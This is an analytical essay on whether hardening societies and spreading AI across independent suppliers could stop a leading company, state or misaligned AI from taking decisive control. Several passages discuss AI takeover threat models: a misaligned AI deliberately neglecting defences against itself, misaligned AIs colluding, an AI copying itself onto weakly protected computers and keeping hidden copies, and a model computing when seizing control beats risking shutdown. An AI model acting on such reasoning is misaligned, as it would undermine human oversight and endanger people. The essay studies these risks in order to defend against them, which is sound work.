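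By November 2026, rivals had some warning even of progress inside companies. Foreign governments could learn from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress was speeding up, but the redactions kept them from telling how far it had gone.

Partial warnings can be dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that a state that believes a rival could gain a decisive advantage might go to war to prevent it, even if no such advantage is possible. A government that expects to be helpless in two years may prefer to fight now. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it very likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it very unlikely.

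A company could provoke such an attack without its government's involvement. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. They might see a private laboratory's late acceleration the same way.

The leader could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but it would struggle to make the promise believable. Breaking a promise normally damages a state's reputation, but a state about to dominate all the others might care little about that. Its government could also change, or become more ambitious as its power grew. Patell and Guest therefore look for steps that would make domination difficult even if a later government wanted it. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow.

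Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether decisive control is possible, or expect to catch up later. Rivals then need less reassurance, because waiting looks less dangerous than war. Well-hidden submarines and reliable backup communications would have a similar effect, because a government that trusts them to survive the leader's first attack has less reason to attack a data centre while it still can.

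## Could the spread of AI make the leader's task easier?

Most firms and public bodies don't have their own AI but rent access to models on a supplier's computers, and that supplier might become the late leader. China's developers, however, could keep running their own AI if American companies cut them off.

Diffusion can mean that many people use AI, or that many actors control capable AI independently. An actor has independent control if it can keep its AI running, and keep it unchanged, without anyone else's permission. If a billion people used the models of two or three companies, many people would use AI but few actors would control it independently. Wide use is enough for some hardening, such as repairing software before the late acceleration. Resisting the leader after that requires independent control, because the leader would be very unlikely to supply AI for use against itself.

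### Many users, few suppliers

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on what counts as use. Benaich (2026) compares several in *AI adoption in 2026*. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one part of its work. Ramp, an American payments company, counts only businesses that paid for AI in a given month, which 56.8% of its customers did in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

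Much of this use is light. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the top 1% of firms spent about $10,200. A firm that spends $16 per employee is probably paying for some chatbot subscriptions and is unlikely to have AI checking all its systems for weaknesses.

Few companies supply AI models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, says that Anthropic receives more than half of what businesses spend on direct access to models. Some months earlier, a survey of 100 large companies by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder, which reports what those companies expected for 2026, describes the market as an oligopoly.

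| Source | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on direct model access, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| The Decoder, on a16z's survey | Large companies' expected model spending, 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Kharazian | Businesses that paid the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |

Each investor's figures rank the company it had invested in first, so neither set reliably shows which company leads. But in both sets, three companies receive about nine-tenths of the money. Ramp's figures also show that many customers have a second supplier. The shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least half of the businesses that pay for AI must be paying both.

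Spending understates the role of models that anyone can download. Menlo Ventures found that open-source models accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of use. Some users still depend on another company's computers to run these models, so the 19% figure does not measure independent control.

Government use has grown quickly too. The Pentagon has given 3 million military and civilian workers access to GenAI.mil, an AI platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported that more than 2 million people had used it in one week. Its users had relied on Google's Gemini until the Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three suppliers are American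 companies developing their own frontier models.

### Models that a supplier can withdraw or alter

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, to ensure it complied.

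The shutdown was brief, but it alarmed European governments. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks they overreacted. Reiners argues that US officials were responding hastily to an alleged way to bypass the models' safeguards, and that export controls were the only tool they had. If the US government wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. Even so, the European Union's most senior digital official asked Washington to guarantee future access and left without a promise.

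That reassurance depends on the supplier and its government caring about lost business. A late leader that expected to control the world within months would have little reason to care. It could also act at the worst moment for its customers, such as the first day of an attack.

Customers notice at once when a supplier withdraws a model, but may not notice a change in how the model behaves. The US government raised this danger in its dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the government argued that Anthropic could disable its model or alter its behaviour during a war. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it can't monitor or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed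 it, and that the Pentagon can test each model before deployment.

The courts disagreed. A Californian judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's treatment of Anthropic unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel measure. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

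Anthropic's answer applies to a model that the customer runs in its own secure system. A hospital or bank that uses a model over the internet has no such protection, because the supplier can replace the model at any time. A hostile supplier would not give customers months to stop using its model, and even the Pentagon could not stop using Claude overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon allowed six months to phase Claude out, to avoid disrupting critical operations.

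A supplier's power to refuse can also protect the public, for example from a head of government who wants to use AI in a coup. An army that takes full control of its models is safer from an AI company that turns out to be the late leader, but the public then has less protection from whoever commands the army.

Vitalik Buterin sees a similar choice in policing and other physical security. Governments could combine local and open-source technology, or "all depend on Palantir", an American company that supplies data systems to armed forces and police. He thinks choices made over the next few years will decide which happens.

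### Different models, the same mistakes

Customers who use several suppliers gain little if all the models miss the same attack. Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared method can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave everyone worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. A bank may sensibly pick the model with the best record at finding flaws, but if every bank picks that model, a flaw it misses may remain in all their systems.

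Models from different companies also tend to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that a system can have less variety than its number of suppliers suggests.

An experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), suggests how much reliability is lost when models' mistakes are correlated. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, then combined five models' programs by majority vote. The vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' mistakes had been independent.

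Suppose, for example, that five AI reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous programs. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would approve about 0.9%. If using five reviewers gave less than half of that improvement, a majority would still approve more than 5%.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites findings that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others' work favours models similar to itself. Adding a second supplier may therefore help less near the end of a long gradual phase than at the beginning.

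*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that how much of models' shared error is attributed to monoculture can change drastically with the choice of models and questions, and with the assumption about what independent models would do. Even models developed in complete isolation would often get misleading questions wrong together. Shared errors expose defenders whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy will work. A model with different training data may avoid mistakes caused by shared data, but not those caused by the difficulty of the problem.

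### More for an intruder to take over

Someone who breaks into a chatbot account can read the conversations. Someone who takes over a personal agent with access to email and payments can also write to the owner's colleagues and spend the owner's money. Hijacking a robot would let them act in the physical world.

Menlo Ventures found that agents now account for 80% of the text that models process on OpenRouter, a large service through which developers use hundreds of models. Agent traffic there has grown 37-fold since early February, when it overtook human use.

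The total danger can grow even as security improves. If agents do 37 times as much work and the share an intruder could take over falls by nine-tenths, the intruder can still take over 3.7 times as much as before. The same agents can also watch for intruders, so the outcome depends on whether their owners use them that way.

Large stocks of chips present a similar problem. Higher rental prices hold back a newcomer that has to pay for computing power, but an AI able to break into data centres could steal it, and would find far more to steal after a gradual phase than before one. This adds to the free energy that earlier, weaker AI could not use up.

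### Sales that pay for the leader's research

Defenders who buy AI help to fund the next model, even if its developer never releases it. Businesses' spending on AI, excluding the cost of developing models, had reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures. The leading laboratories received 69% of it. Every dollar spent on developing models brought in $1.70 of revenue, though part of that revenue has to pay for running them.

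Revenue widens the leader's lead only if its competitors earn less. Menlo's figures suggest some movement in that direction, since Anthropic's share of spending on direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. But Kharazian found that the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month, and expects a three-way race. Prices are also falling. The average price of processing a given amount of text fell 21% in a month, while total spending rose only 1.65%.

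Most defenders contribute very little of the revenue that funds the leader's research. In Kharazian's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical firms backed by venture capital. If every hospital and water company stopped buying AI, the leader would lose very little revenue, but they would lose a way to protect themselves. The fact that wide use helps fund the leader's research is therefore a weak reason to discourage it.

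### Would a misaligned AI build the defences that could stop it?

Buterin expects AI to develop much of the technology that protects people from AI. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2025 post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that the allied AIs in *AI 2027* could fail to develop any defence that would prevent their own takeover, or could develop a poor one. Demski thought the defenders would need many more independent sources of power than the scenario has. Even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

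Tom Davidson replied that neglecting a defence would be risky for the AI. People might notice that it had missed an idea it should have had, and train it to stop holding back. The training might even remove its misalignment. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would then have a reason to do the work properly. Davidson proposed comparing the AI's suggestions with a list from human experts, which would make people more likely to notice neglect.

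Kokotajlo accepted that people might notice gaps but doubted that they would agree on what the gaps meant. An AI or a company can have innocent reasons for preferring one project to another. But he conceded that a company whose employees all wanted the defences and distrusted the AI would be "a different situation". He had pictured leaders who trusted their AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, while only a few junior employees suspected anything.

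So the two sides disagree less about the comparison than about who would act on it. If a company's leaders decide in advance what to do when the AI misses an important defence, they don't have to reach agreement during a race, though even Davidson doubted that a company would plan ahead this way.

The comparison is also limited to ideas that human experts can have, so it should work well while the AI is about as good as the experts and worse as the AI surpasses them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought learning to tell whether an AI is aligned was more important than building an aligned AI of human ability. With a reliable test for alignment, people could determine what a gap meant.

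### Could several misaligned AIs cooperate?

Independent suppliers would help if their AIs exposed one another's failures, but not if the AIs were all misaligned and took over together, as Lukas Finnveden feared.

A reader posting as GideonF doubted that the AIs would cooperate, because one of them might do better by helping people defeat the others. If there were three AIs, each might get a third of all future resources by cooperating, but people could offer one of them 80%. An AI that was certain of its third would expect to get more from the human offer if it thought the chance of receiving the 80% was above about 42%.

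Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people can't make a real agreement with a superintelligence, because they could neither enforce it nor check that the AI meant to keep it. Ruthenis expected the superintelligence to turn on people once it no longer needed them. Davidson was more hopeful, because people can back their offers with the law, while AIs that seize power might turn on one another, as revolutionaries often do after they win.

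Finnveden expected the AIs to rely on bargaining power instead of promises, by arranging for each of them to keep some after the takeover. He also thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson pointed out that a small share might satisfy an AI that valued each additional resource less than the last, and that a few people could make such an offer. Finnveden replied that a few people could hardly give an AI legal rights that nobody would later take away, so a government would probably have to take part.

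By the end of the exchange, Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, whereas people might not. The exchange depends on guesses about what such AIs would want, but it suggests that independent suppliers offer better protection when the late leader is a company or a government, since it can't order its competitors' AIs to join in.

### Other sources of AI and what they cost

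A government can buy AI from several independent suppliers, as the Pentagon now does. It then has to test and maintain each system, and sometimes use a model that isn't the best available. Finnveden thought a government might let AIs from different companies run different military units. That would make it harder for one supplier to seize the army, but this protection would be weaker if the models share weaknesses.

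*Open-weight models* solve the problem of withdrawal, because nobody can recall or change a downloaded copy. Buterin, who wants technology to spread so that nobody gets far ahead, considers hostility to open models risky, and Kokotajlo agreed that it is. Reiners expects cheap Chinese open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi to be very tempting to Europeans who worry about American suppliers. However, a user who wants a better model must still wait for the developer to release one.

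The main drawback of releasing models openly is misuse. Yonathan Arbel, another participant in the 2025 discussion, noted that people have already removed the safeguards from many open models, and that a future breakthrough might run on a small amount of rented computing power. Developers can't recall an open model if somebody uses it to plan an attack. Delaying a release lengthens the adaptation buffer but leaves defenders with older AI than the leader has. Buterin himself would not favor speeding up frontier AI merely because its developers published it.

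With *publicly owned AI*, one or more governments would run models for hospitals, utilities and other public services. Buterin supports such projects partly because the operators of essential infrastructure could then use new abilities quickly. Menlo's figures imply that developers spend roughly $100 billion a year on models, and a public project with a small part of that budget would probably fall behind. Reiners reports that the European Union and Canada have looked at joining forces, which would spread the cost. Public ownership could also give a government the means to become the late leader. Buterin regards actors close to the military as the main source of risk, so he would presumably want such a project kept away from them.

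*Locally run defensive tools* stay under the control of the person or organisation they protect. A hospital could scan its messages and monitor its network on its own machines, even if every outside supplier cut it off. It would need chips and staff, and would usually have to use a smaller model. The loyal personal AI that Buterin proposes would be one such tool. Kokotajlo objects that in the darker ending of *AI 2027* nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so running one locally would not help.

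Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and hoping that it is aligned, but would rather have international control of AI development than a balance among many owners. He thinks international control could work even if attack generally beats defence. He compared it to the UN Security Council, which is a single authority only in a weak sense. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the council's five permanent members can each veto any decision, and that two of them, the United States and China, are the main competitors in AI.

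## Would hardening close the window or only raise the cost of acting?

Hardening of software, cities, governments and rival states would lower a late leader's chance of success, but the leader might still think the chance good enough. That depends on the stakes. Suppose success would bring the leader a gain of B, and failure would cost it C, both compared with doing nothing. If its chance of success is p, it can expect to come out ahead only when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which means

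p > C / (B + C).

If the leader would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, acting is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if it would lose nine times as much as it would gain.

Hardening closes the window if no plausible lead would raise the leader's chance of success above this threshold. It only adds to the drawbacks of acting if the chance stays above the threshold but success would kill more people, take longer or expose the leader sooner. Against a given defence, the leader might have a 40% chance when its AI is three times as capable as everyone else's, but a 95% chance when it is sixty times as capable. If the lead could grow that large, the defence has only delayed the window.

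Losses from a successful attack can also raise the chance of success the leader needs before it will act. Suppose the gain from success (B) and the loss from failure (C) are both 10, so the leader needs a chance above 50%, and it has an 80% chance. If hardening means the leader would lose 5 even if its attack succeeded, its net gain falls to 5 and it needs 67%, so it would still act. If it would lose 8, it needs 83% and would hold back, although the attack would probably have worked. Such losses can therefore close the window, but only if the leader cares about them.

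### Eight opponents or one

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a leader in control of one of them would face eight others. Suppose it has a 95% chance of neutralising each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance against all eight is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%.

If one weakness would defeat all eight opponents, such as a flaw in shared communications equipment, the chance of beating them all stays at 95%. A leader that needs a 50% chance would act whether or not its opponents shared a weakness, but one that needs 90% would act only if they did, because a 90% chance of beating eight independent opponents requires nearly 99% against each.

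Further hardening also helps more when the states' defenses fail independently. If every state reduces the leader's chance against it from 95% to 85%, the leader's chance against all eight falls from 66% to 27%. If the states share a weakness, the same hardening still leaves the leader with an 85% chance against all eight. One well-protected state can also protect the others. If the leader has a 50% chance against that state and 95% against each of the other seven, its chance against all eight is 35%.

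The leader may not have to defeat all eight, since some could be its allies. If it has a 95% chance of defeating each of two opponents, its chance of defeating both is about 90%. If several opponents depend on the same AI supplier, they could also, in effect, be one opponent.

### When partial failure deters

Buterin expects that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, similarly argues that taking power from humanity would help an AI achieve most goals but would also have expected downsides, and that if these outweigh the benefits, people should not expect the AI to try.

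Buterin's deterrent is strongest against an AI that is already rich, secure and patient, and weak against one with little to lose. Suppose an AI controls 80% of the resources it cares about and would lose them all if an attack failed. Success would gain it the other 20%, so it would attack only if its chance of success were above 80%. An AI that controls 20% would gain 80% by succeeding and lose 20% by failing, so it would attack at any chance above 20%.

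For hardening to deter an attack, partial failure must also hurt the attacker. If clean air and early detection saved half of humanity from a biological attack, but the AI still owned most of the factories and weapons, the survivors might be unable to punish it. In his reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo agreed that a conflict would probably be messier than the clean strike in *AI 2027*, perhaps a long, chaotic war. He still thought humanity's position would be grim if the first superintelligence was misaligned and both its developer and the US government trusted it, because by then the AI would be better at strategy and start from a stronger position.

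So defences that preserve the ability to retaliate, such as working factories and armed forces outside the leader's control, add more to this kind of deterrence than defences that only keep people alive. Protecting people is still worthwhile for its own sake.

### Stopping projects, disarming a rival, ruling the world

Decisive action covers aims of very different difficulty.

| Aim | What the leader must disable or control | How long the result must last |
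|---|---|---|
| Stopping rival AI projects | Data centres, then the means of rebuilding them | As long as anyone might start again |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | Almost every weapon, or the networks that control them | Until the rival can no longer rearm |
| Ruling the world | Every armed opponent, then governments and populations | Indefinitely |

Governments may attempt the first aim with fairly ordinary methods. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described a "Plan B" in which the United States slows its own AI development a little and slows China's by force. The mildest version uses strict export controls, a stronger one uses cyber sabotage, and the most extreme uses physical strikes. Because nuclear threats are less believable against such limited attacks, hardening would probably make this aim harder to achieve but not impossible.

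A single attack would not stop a rival for long, however. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson considers a country with advanced robots. If an attacker destroyed its data centres, its chip factories could soon replace them, and if the chip factories were destroyed too, its robots could rebuild those. The attacker would have to destroy all three, which by then might make up most of the country's physical economy. Automation during the gradual phase would therefore make it harder to stop a rival for good, because the rival could rebuild faster.

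Disarming a rival leaves much less room for error, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. States can exploit this by making some weapons very hard to find, but they may not be able to do so quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due to be finished in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in such a submarine, the navy might have no good way to fix it. A six-year gradual phase could be long enough to build better decoys and backup radios but too short to build a new submarine fleet.

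Ruling the world requires the leader to keep winning. Patell and Guest count a strategic advantage as decisive only if its holder can keep it indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that sufficiently capable AI would let the leading actor keep its advantage indefinitely. A leader without such AI could win a war and then lose control of the places it had conquered. Hardening is most likely to defeat this third aim, because defenders get many chances to spoil it. But an AI that had persuaded people to accept its rule would face far less resistance.

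### Who would be put off by a higher price?

A law-abiding company has the most reasons to hold back. Otto and SammyDMartin examine what the law would let an AI do to stop a dangerous one. An AI run by a private security firm could defend its clients' computers but could do little outside them. A police AI could act only after someone broke the law, and only in its own country. An AI run by an army or secret service could act abroad but might start a war. A hostile AI could ignore these legal limits and steal money, break into servers and blackmail people.

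The lawful side has some advantages, including public trust, legal sources of money, and help from the authorities. But Otto and SammyDMartin describe a trap for a well-meaning developer. If its powerful AI broke the law even slightly, the backlash might be so great that the AI would have to take over the world just to continue, forcing the company to do what it had hoped to prevent.

A state can legally do more than a company, but it has cities that others can destroy. A small group of executives or officials would risk prison or death if a coup failed, which may deter them even if they care little about other people. A misaligned AI might put no value on human deaths. It would still care about losing its computers or being unable to pursue its goals, but if it had hidden copies of itself, it might still be able to take control after retaliation against its main data centres.

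This difference could make hardening dangerous. Suppose every leader gains 100 from success and loses 100 from failure, so each acts only if its chance of success is above 50%. Defenders then change the world so that a successful attack would kill millions of people. A humane company counts those deaths as a loss of 90, which reduces its gain from success to 10, so it now needs a chance of about 91%. A misaligned AI ignores the deaths and still needs only 50%. If both have a 70% chance of success, only the AI acts.

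If the defenders had instead reduced the chance of success to 40%, neither would act. Protection that prevents an attack from working is therefore better than protection that makes the consequences worse, such as automated retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This could deter a government that values its cities, but it would do much less to deter an AI that doesn't value them, and it could start a war by mistake.

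Even leaders who value human life may not be deterred by a risk of disaster that they expect to face anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors racing to deploy an advanced AI that might go wrong and ruin both. If the risk of ruin is 20% whoever goes first, a competitor that waits still faces that 20%, because its rival will go ahead, and it loses the race in the other 80% of cases. Because the risk is the same either way, making the disaster worse gives neither competitor more reason to wait.

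Tan's model is about deploying AI, but its reasoning also applies to a leader that expects somebody to take decisive action soon, whatever it does. The reasoning fails if the rival would also wait, or if the careful side is less likely to cause a disaster. Tan proposes making each competitor pay for the damage it causes and giving the loser a share of the winner's gains. For a late leader, the equivalent would be a defence that ensures failure would harm the leader in particular, and a believable promise that it will do well if it holds back.

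Advocates of a pivotal act would object that hardening stops a careful leader from taking control and leaves the world to a careless one. Buterin answers that a single dominant AI is itself a danger, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Both points have merit, and which matters more depends on how reliably people can tell a trustworthy leader from an untrustworthy one. If they can't do this reliably, they are safer with defences that work against both.

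### Could the window close altogether?

The best argument that hardening could close the window rests on retaliation. As Patell and Guest explain, a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it can accept. That requires several difficult technologies to work at once. Coates, whom they cite, concludes that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to get such an advantage.

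One participant in an online debate extended this to well-meaning leaders, arguing that if AI improves over a decade or two, early systems smarter than people will still be unable to end the danger by force. The United States can't invade North Korea and then every other country for the same reason: its adversaries could respond with unacceptable harm, up to human extinction. To them, an attempt to save the world by force would look like an unprovoked invasion. When another participant listed the hacking, bribery and blackmail that a superintelligence might use, the first replied that China, Russia, Iran and the United States would already be trying all of these on one another.

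The argument from hardening is that a late leader's preferred methods would be familiar by the time it needed them, and its targets would have had years of practice in resisting them. If those targets were also independent of one another and able to strike back, the leader might never find a plan that met a high threshold.

Hardening might only make acting harder, because AI could improve too quickly for defenders to prepare. In the same debate, a third participant pointed out that AI could develop slowly until it can do research and very quickly afterwards. Decades of theoretical progress might then fit into months, most of it inside computers where rivals can't see it. The participant who had listed hacking and bribery expected a superintelligence to start by copying itself onto perhaps 1% to 10% of the world's computing power, taking the worst-protected machines first. Years of practice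 against human spies and ordinary AI would not prepare anyone for what it worked out there. Byrnes similarly argues that a more competent AI finds opportunities others have missed.

Thinking faster helps the leader only up to a point. A sceptic in the debate noted that chess programs gain less and less from each increase in thinking time, and that research may have to wait for real experiments. But the leader needs only one good plan, and it can avoid the plans that defenders have made too dangerous, for example by using persuasion if missiles would bring retaliation.

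The threat of retaliation is a strong reason to doubt that a state could conquer the world by force, because it would have to defeat every opponent and any it missed could strike back. Retaliation would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that gained control through people who want to cooperate with it, because opponents would not retaliate against a takeover they had not recognised. Hardening could therefore prevent conquest but still allow this kind of takeover.

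### A leader that sees its chance disappearing

The threshold so far assumes that a leader loses nothing by waiting. If waiting itself has an expected cost of W, the leader should act when

p > (C − W) / (B + C).

Suppose the leader would gain 10 if it succeeded and lose 90 if it failed. It would normally need a 90% chance of success to justify acting. If it expects to lose 45 by waiting, perhaps because a rival will overtake it, a 45% chance is enough.

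*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI that people might shut down would gain by seizing control. The AI receives one unit of reward in each period it runs and values each future period 1% less than the one before. If it cooperates, it faces a fixed risk of shutdown in every period. If it seizes control, it loses some reward once and is then safe from shutdown. With a shutdown risk of 1% per period, cooperation is worth about 50 units and control about 99 before subtracting that loss, so the AI gains by seizing control if the loss is below about 49 units.

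Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. The last column below shows the case where it can fail and failure leads to immediate shutdown, but the attempt itself causes no other loss.

| Shutdown risk per period | Highest cost worth paying for certain control | Chance of success at which a free attempt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 90 | 9% |

An AI that expects to run for a long time would try to take control only if it were nearly certain to succeed, while one that expects to be replaced soon would try even with a poor chance. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Otto and SammyDMartin quote, makes the same point about a model that knows its developer will replace it within months. Such attempts would often fail, and a failure would warn everyone else, so an AI that acts this way may be less dangerous than one that waits until it is sure to win.

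Saklakov also finds that peace is unstable if the AI would lose nothing by attacking. People who understand this have reason to shut the AI down first, which gives it more reason to attack. An AI that strongly objects to harming people avoids the problem, because it would see attacking as an effectively infinite loss.

Hardening creates the same pressure if the leader can see it coming. Suppose a leader will act only with at least a 50% chance of success. Its chance is 60% today but will fall to 40% next year, once its rivals have installed new defences. Without the planned defences it would have waited, but now it has a reason to act this year. This danger arises only if the leader's chance is already above its threshold. If the defences are completed while every potential leader still has only a 10% chance, they provoke nobody, which is a good reason to build them in the gradual phase instead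 of rushing them after the acceleration starts.

A leader could also secretly break into a rival's weapons and hope never to use the access. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems, and would then refuse to back down because it believed its deterrent still worked. Conversely, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a country merely thinks an enemy can find its missiles, it could keep them ready for immediate launch and treat ambiguous signals as an attack.

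Of the leader's alternatives, seeking consent is the best for everyone else. A leader that can't safely dominate its rivals may settle for an agreement that protects it from them. Such restraint has precedent. Patell and Guest note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to maintain stability rather than to win a war with the Soviet Union.

### Would it help to delay superintelligence until 2040?

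The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is written as a year-by-year story, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the August interview, Kokotajlo put the chance that governments would adopt something like it at 18%.

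Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, describes how the deal would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, then move the chips into data centres that both could inspect. AI would keep improving, up to a limit that rose at the same rate for both. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they were confident that they had aligned AI, they would give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no human could use them in a coup.

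This would give hardening about ten more years of gradual progress. The country in the earlier example, which improves the air in 8% of its buildings each year, would have more than enough time to finish. The plan would also shrink the leader's advantage. Developers would have to publish their research methods, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists broad diffusion across companies and countries as one of its four principles.

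But the delay would also let computing power build up, making a much faster acceleration possible. Davidson compares this to piling dry tinder near a fire. Under the plan, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the limits held back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, the rapid climb to superintelligence, about five times as fast. In the interview, Kokotajlo gave a lower guess of about three times. The table shows how long a climb that would have taken a year might take if the deal collapsed.

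| Year the deal collapses | Growth in computing power | If tenfold growth means 5 times the speed | If it means 3 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | about 2 weeks | about 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | about 14 hours | 4 or 5 days |

At those speeds, one project might secretly gain a decisive strategic advantage before anybody else could respond. Each side would know this and might break the deal first out of fear. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

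The plan would deter cheating by threatening to destroy computing power. American data centres would be in places like Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and Chinese ones in places like Canada. The data centres would also have switches that let either country disable the other's chips. If one side cheated, the other could return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

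Davidson doubts a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, peace lasts because each side expects retaliation if it strikes. Here, the side that has been cheated must strike first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. In 2040, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed their new chips, so it might well race instead of striking. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems attack without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but bring back the dangers of automated retaliation.

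Another possibility is to limit chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less computing power for a sudden advance to use, and a participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan thought strict limits on chips might gain 15 to 30 years. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson would still start this way, since a government can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres it had already built. Neither version would reliably stop someone from discovering a new kind of AI that needs little computing power.

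A deal also has to last. The main nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended because of Russia's war in Ukraine, then expired in 2026. Alexander writes that a country could secretly build a dangerous AI with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, though this would probably take more than ten years. Economic growth could also upset the balance. If the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, the American economy's size relative to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore limits the growth that AI makes possible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for deciding which uses of AI to allow, short of destroying the other side's computers.

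How much a delay would help depends on the kind of defence. Ten more years would greatly improve defences that work without anyone having to respond, such as verified software, clean air and submarines that are hard to find. Inspections, sabotage and emergency laws require people to notice a problem and act. These defences could be weaker in 2040 than they would have been in 2030 if the deal collapsed and left people only days to respond.
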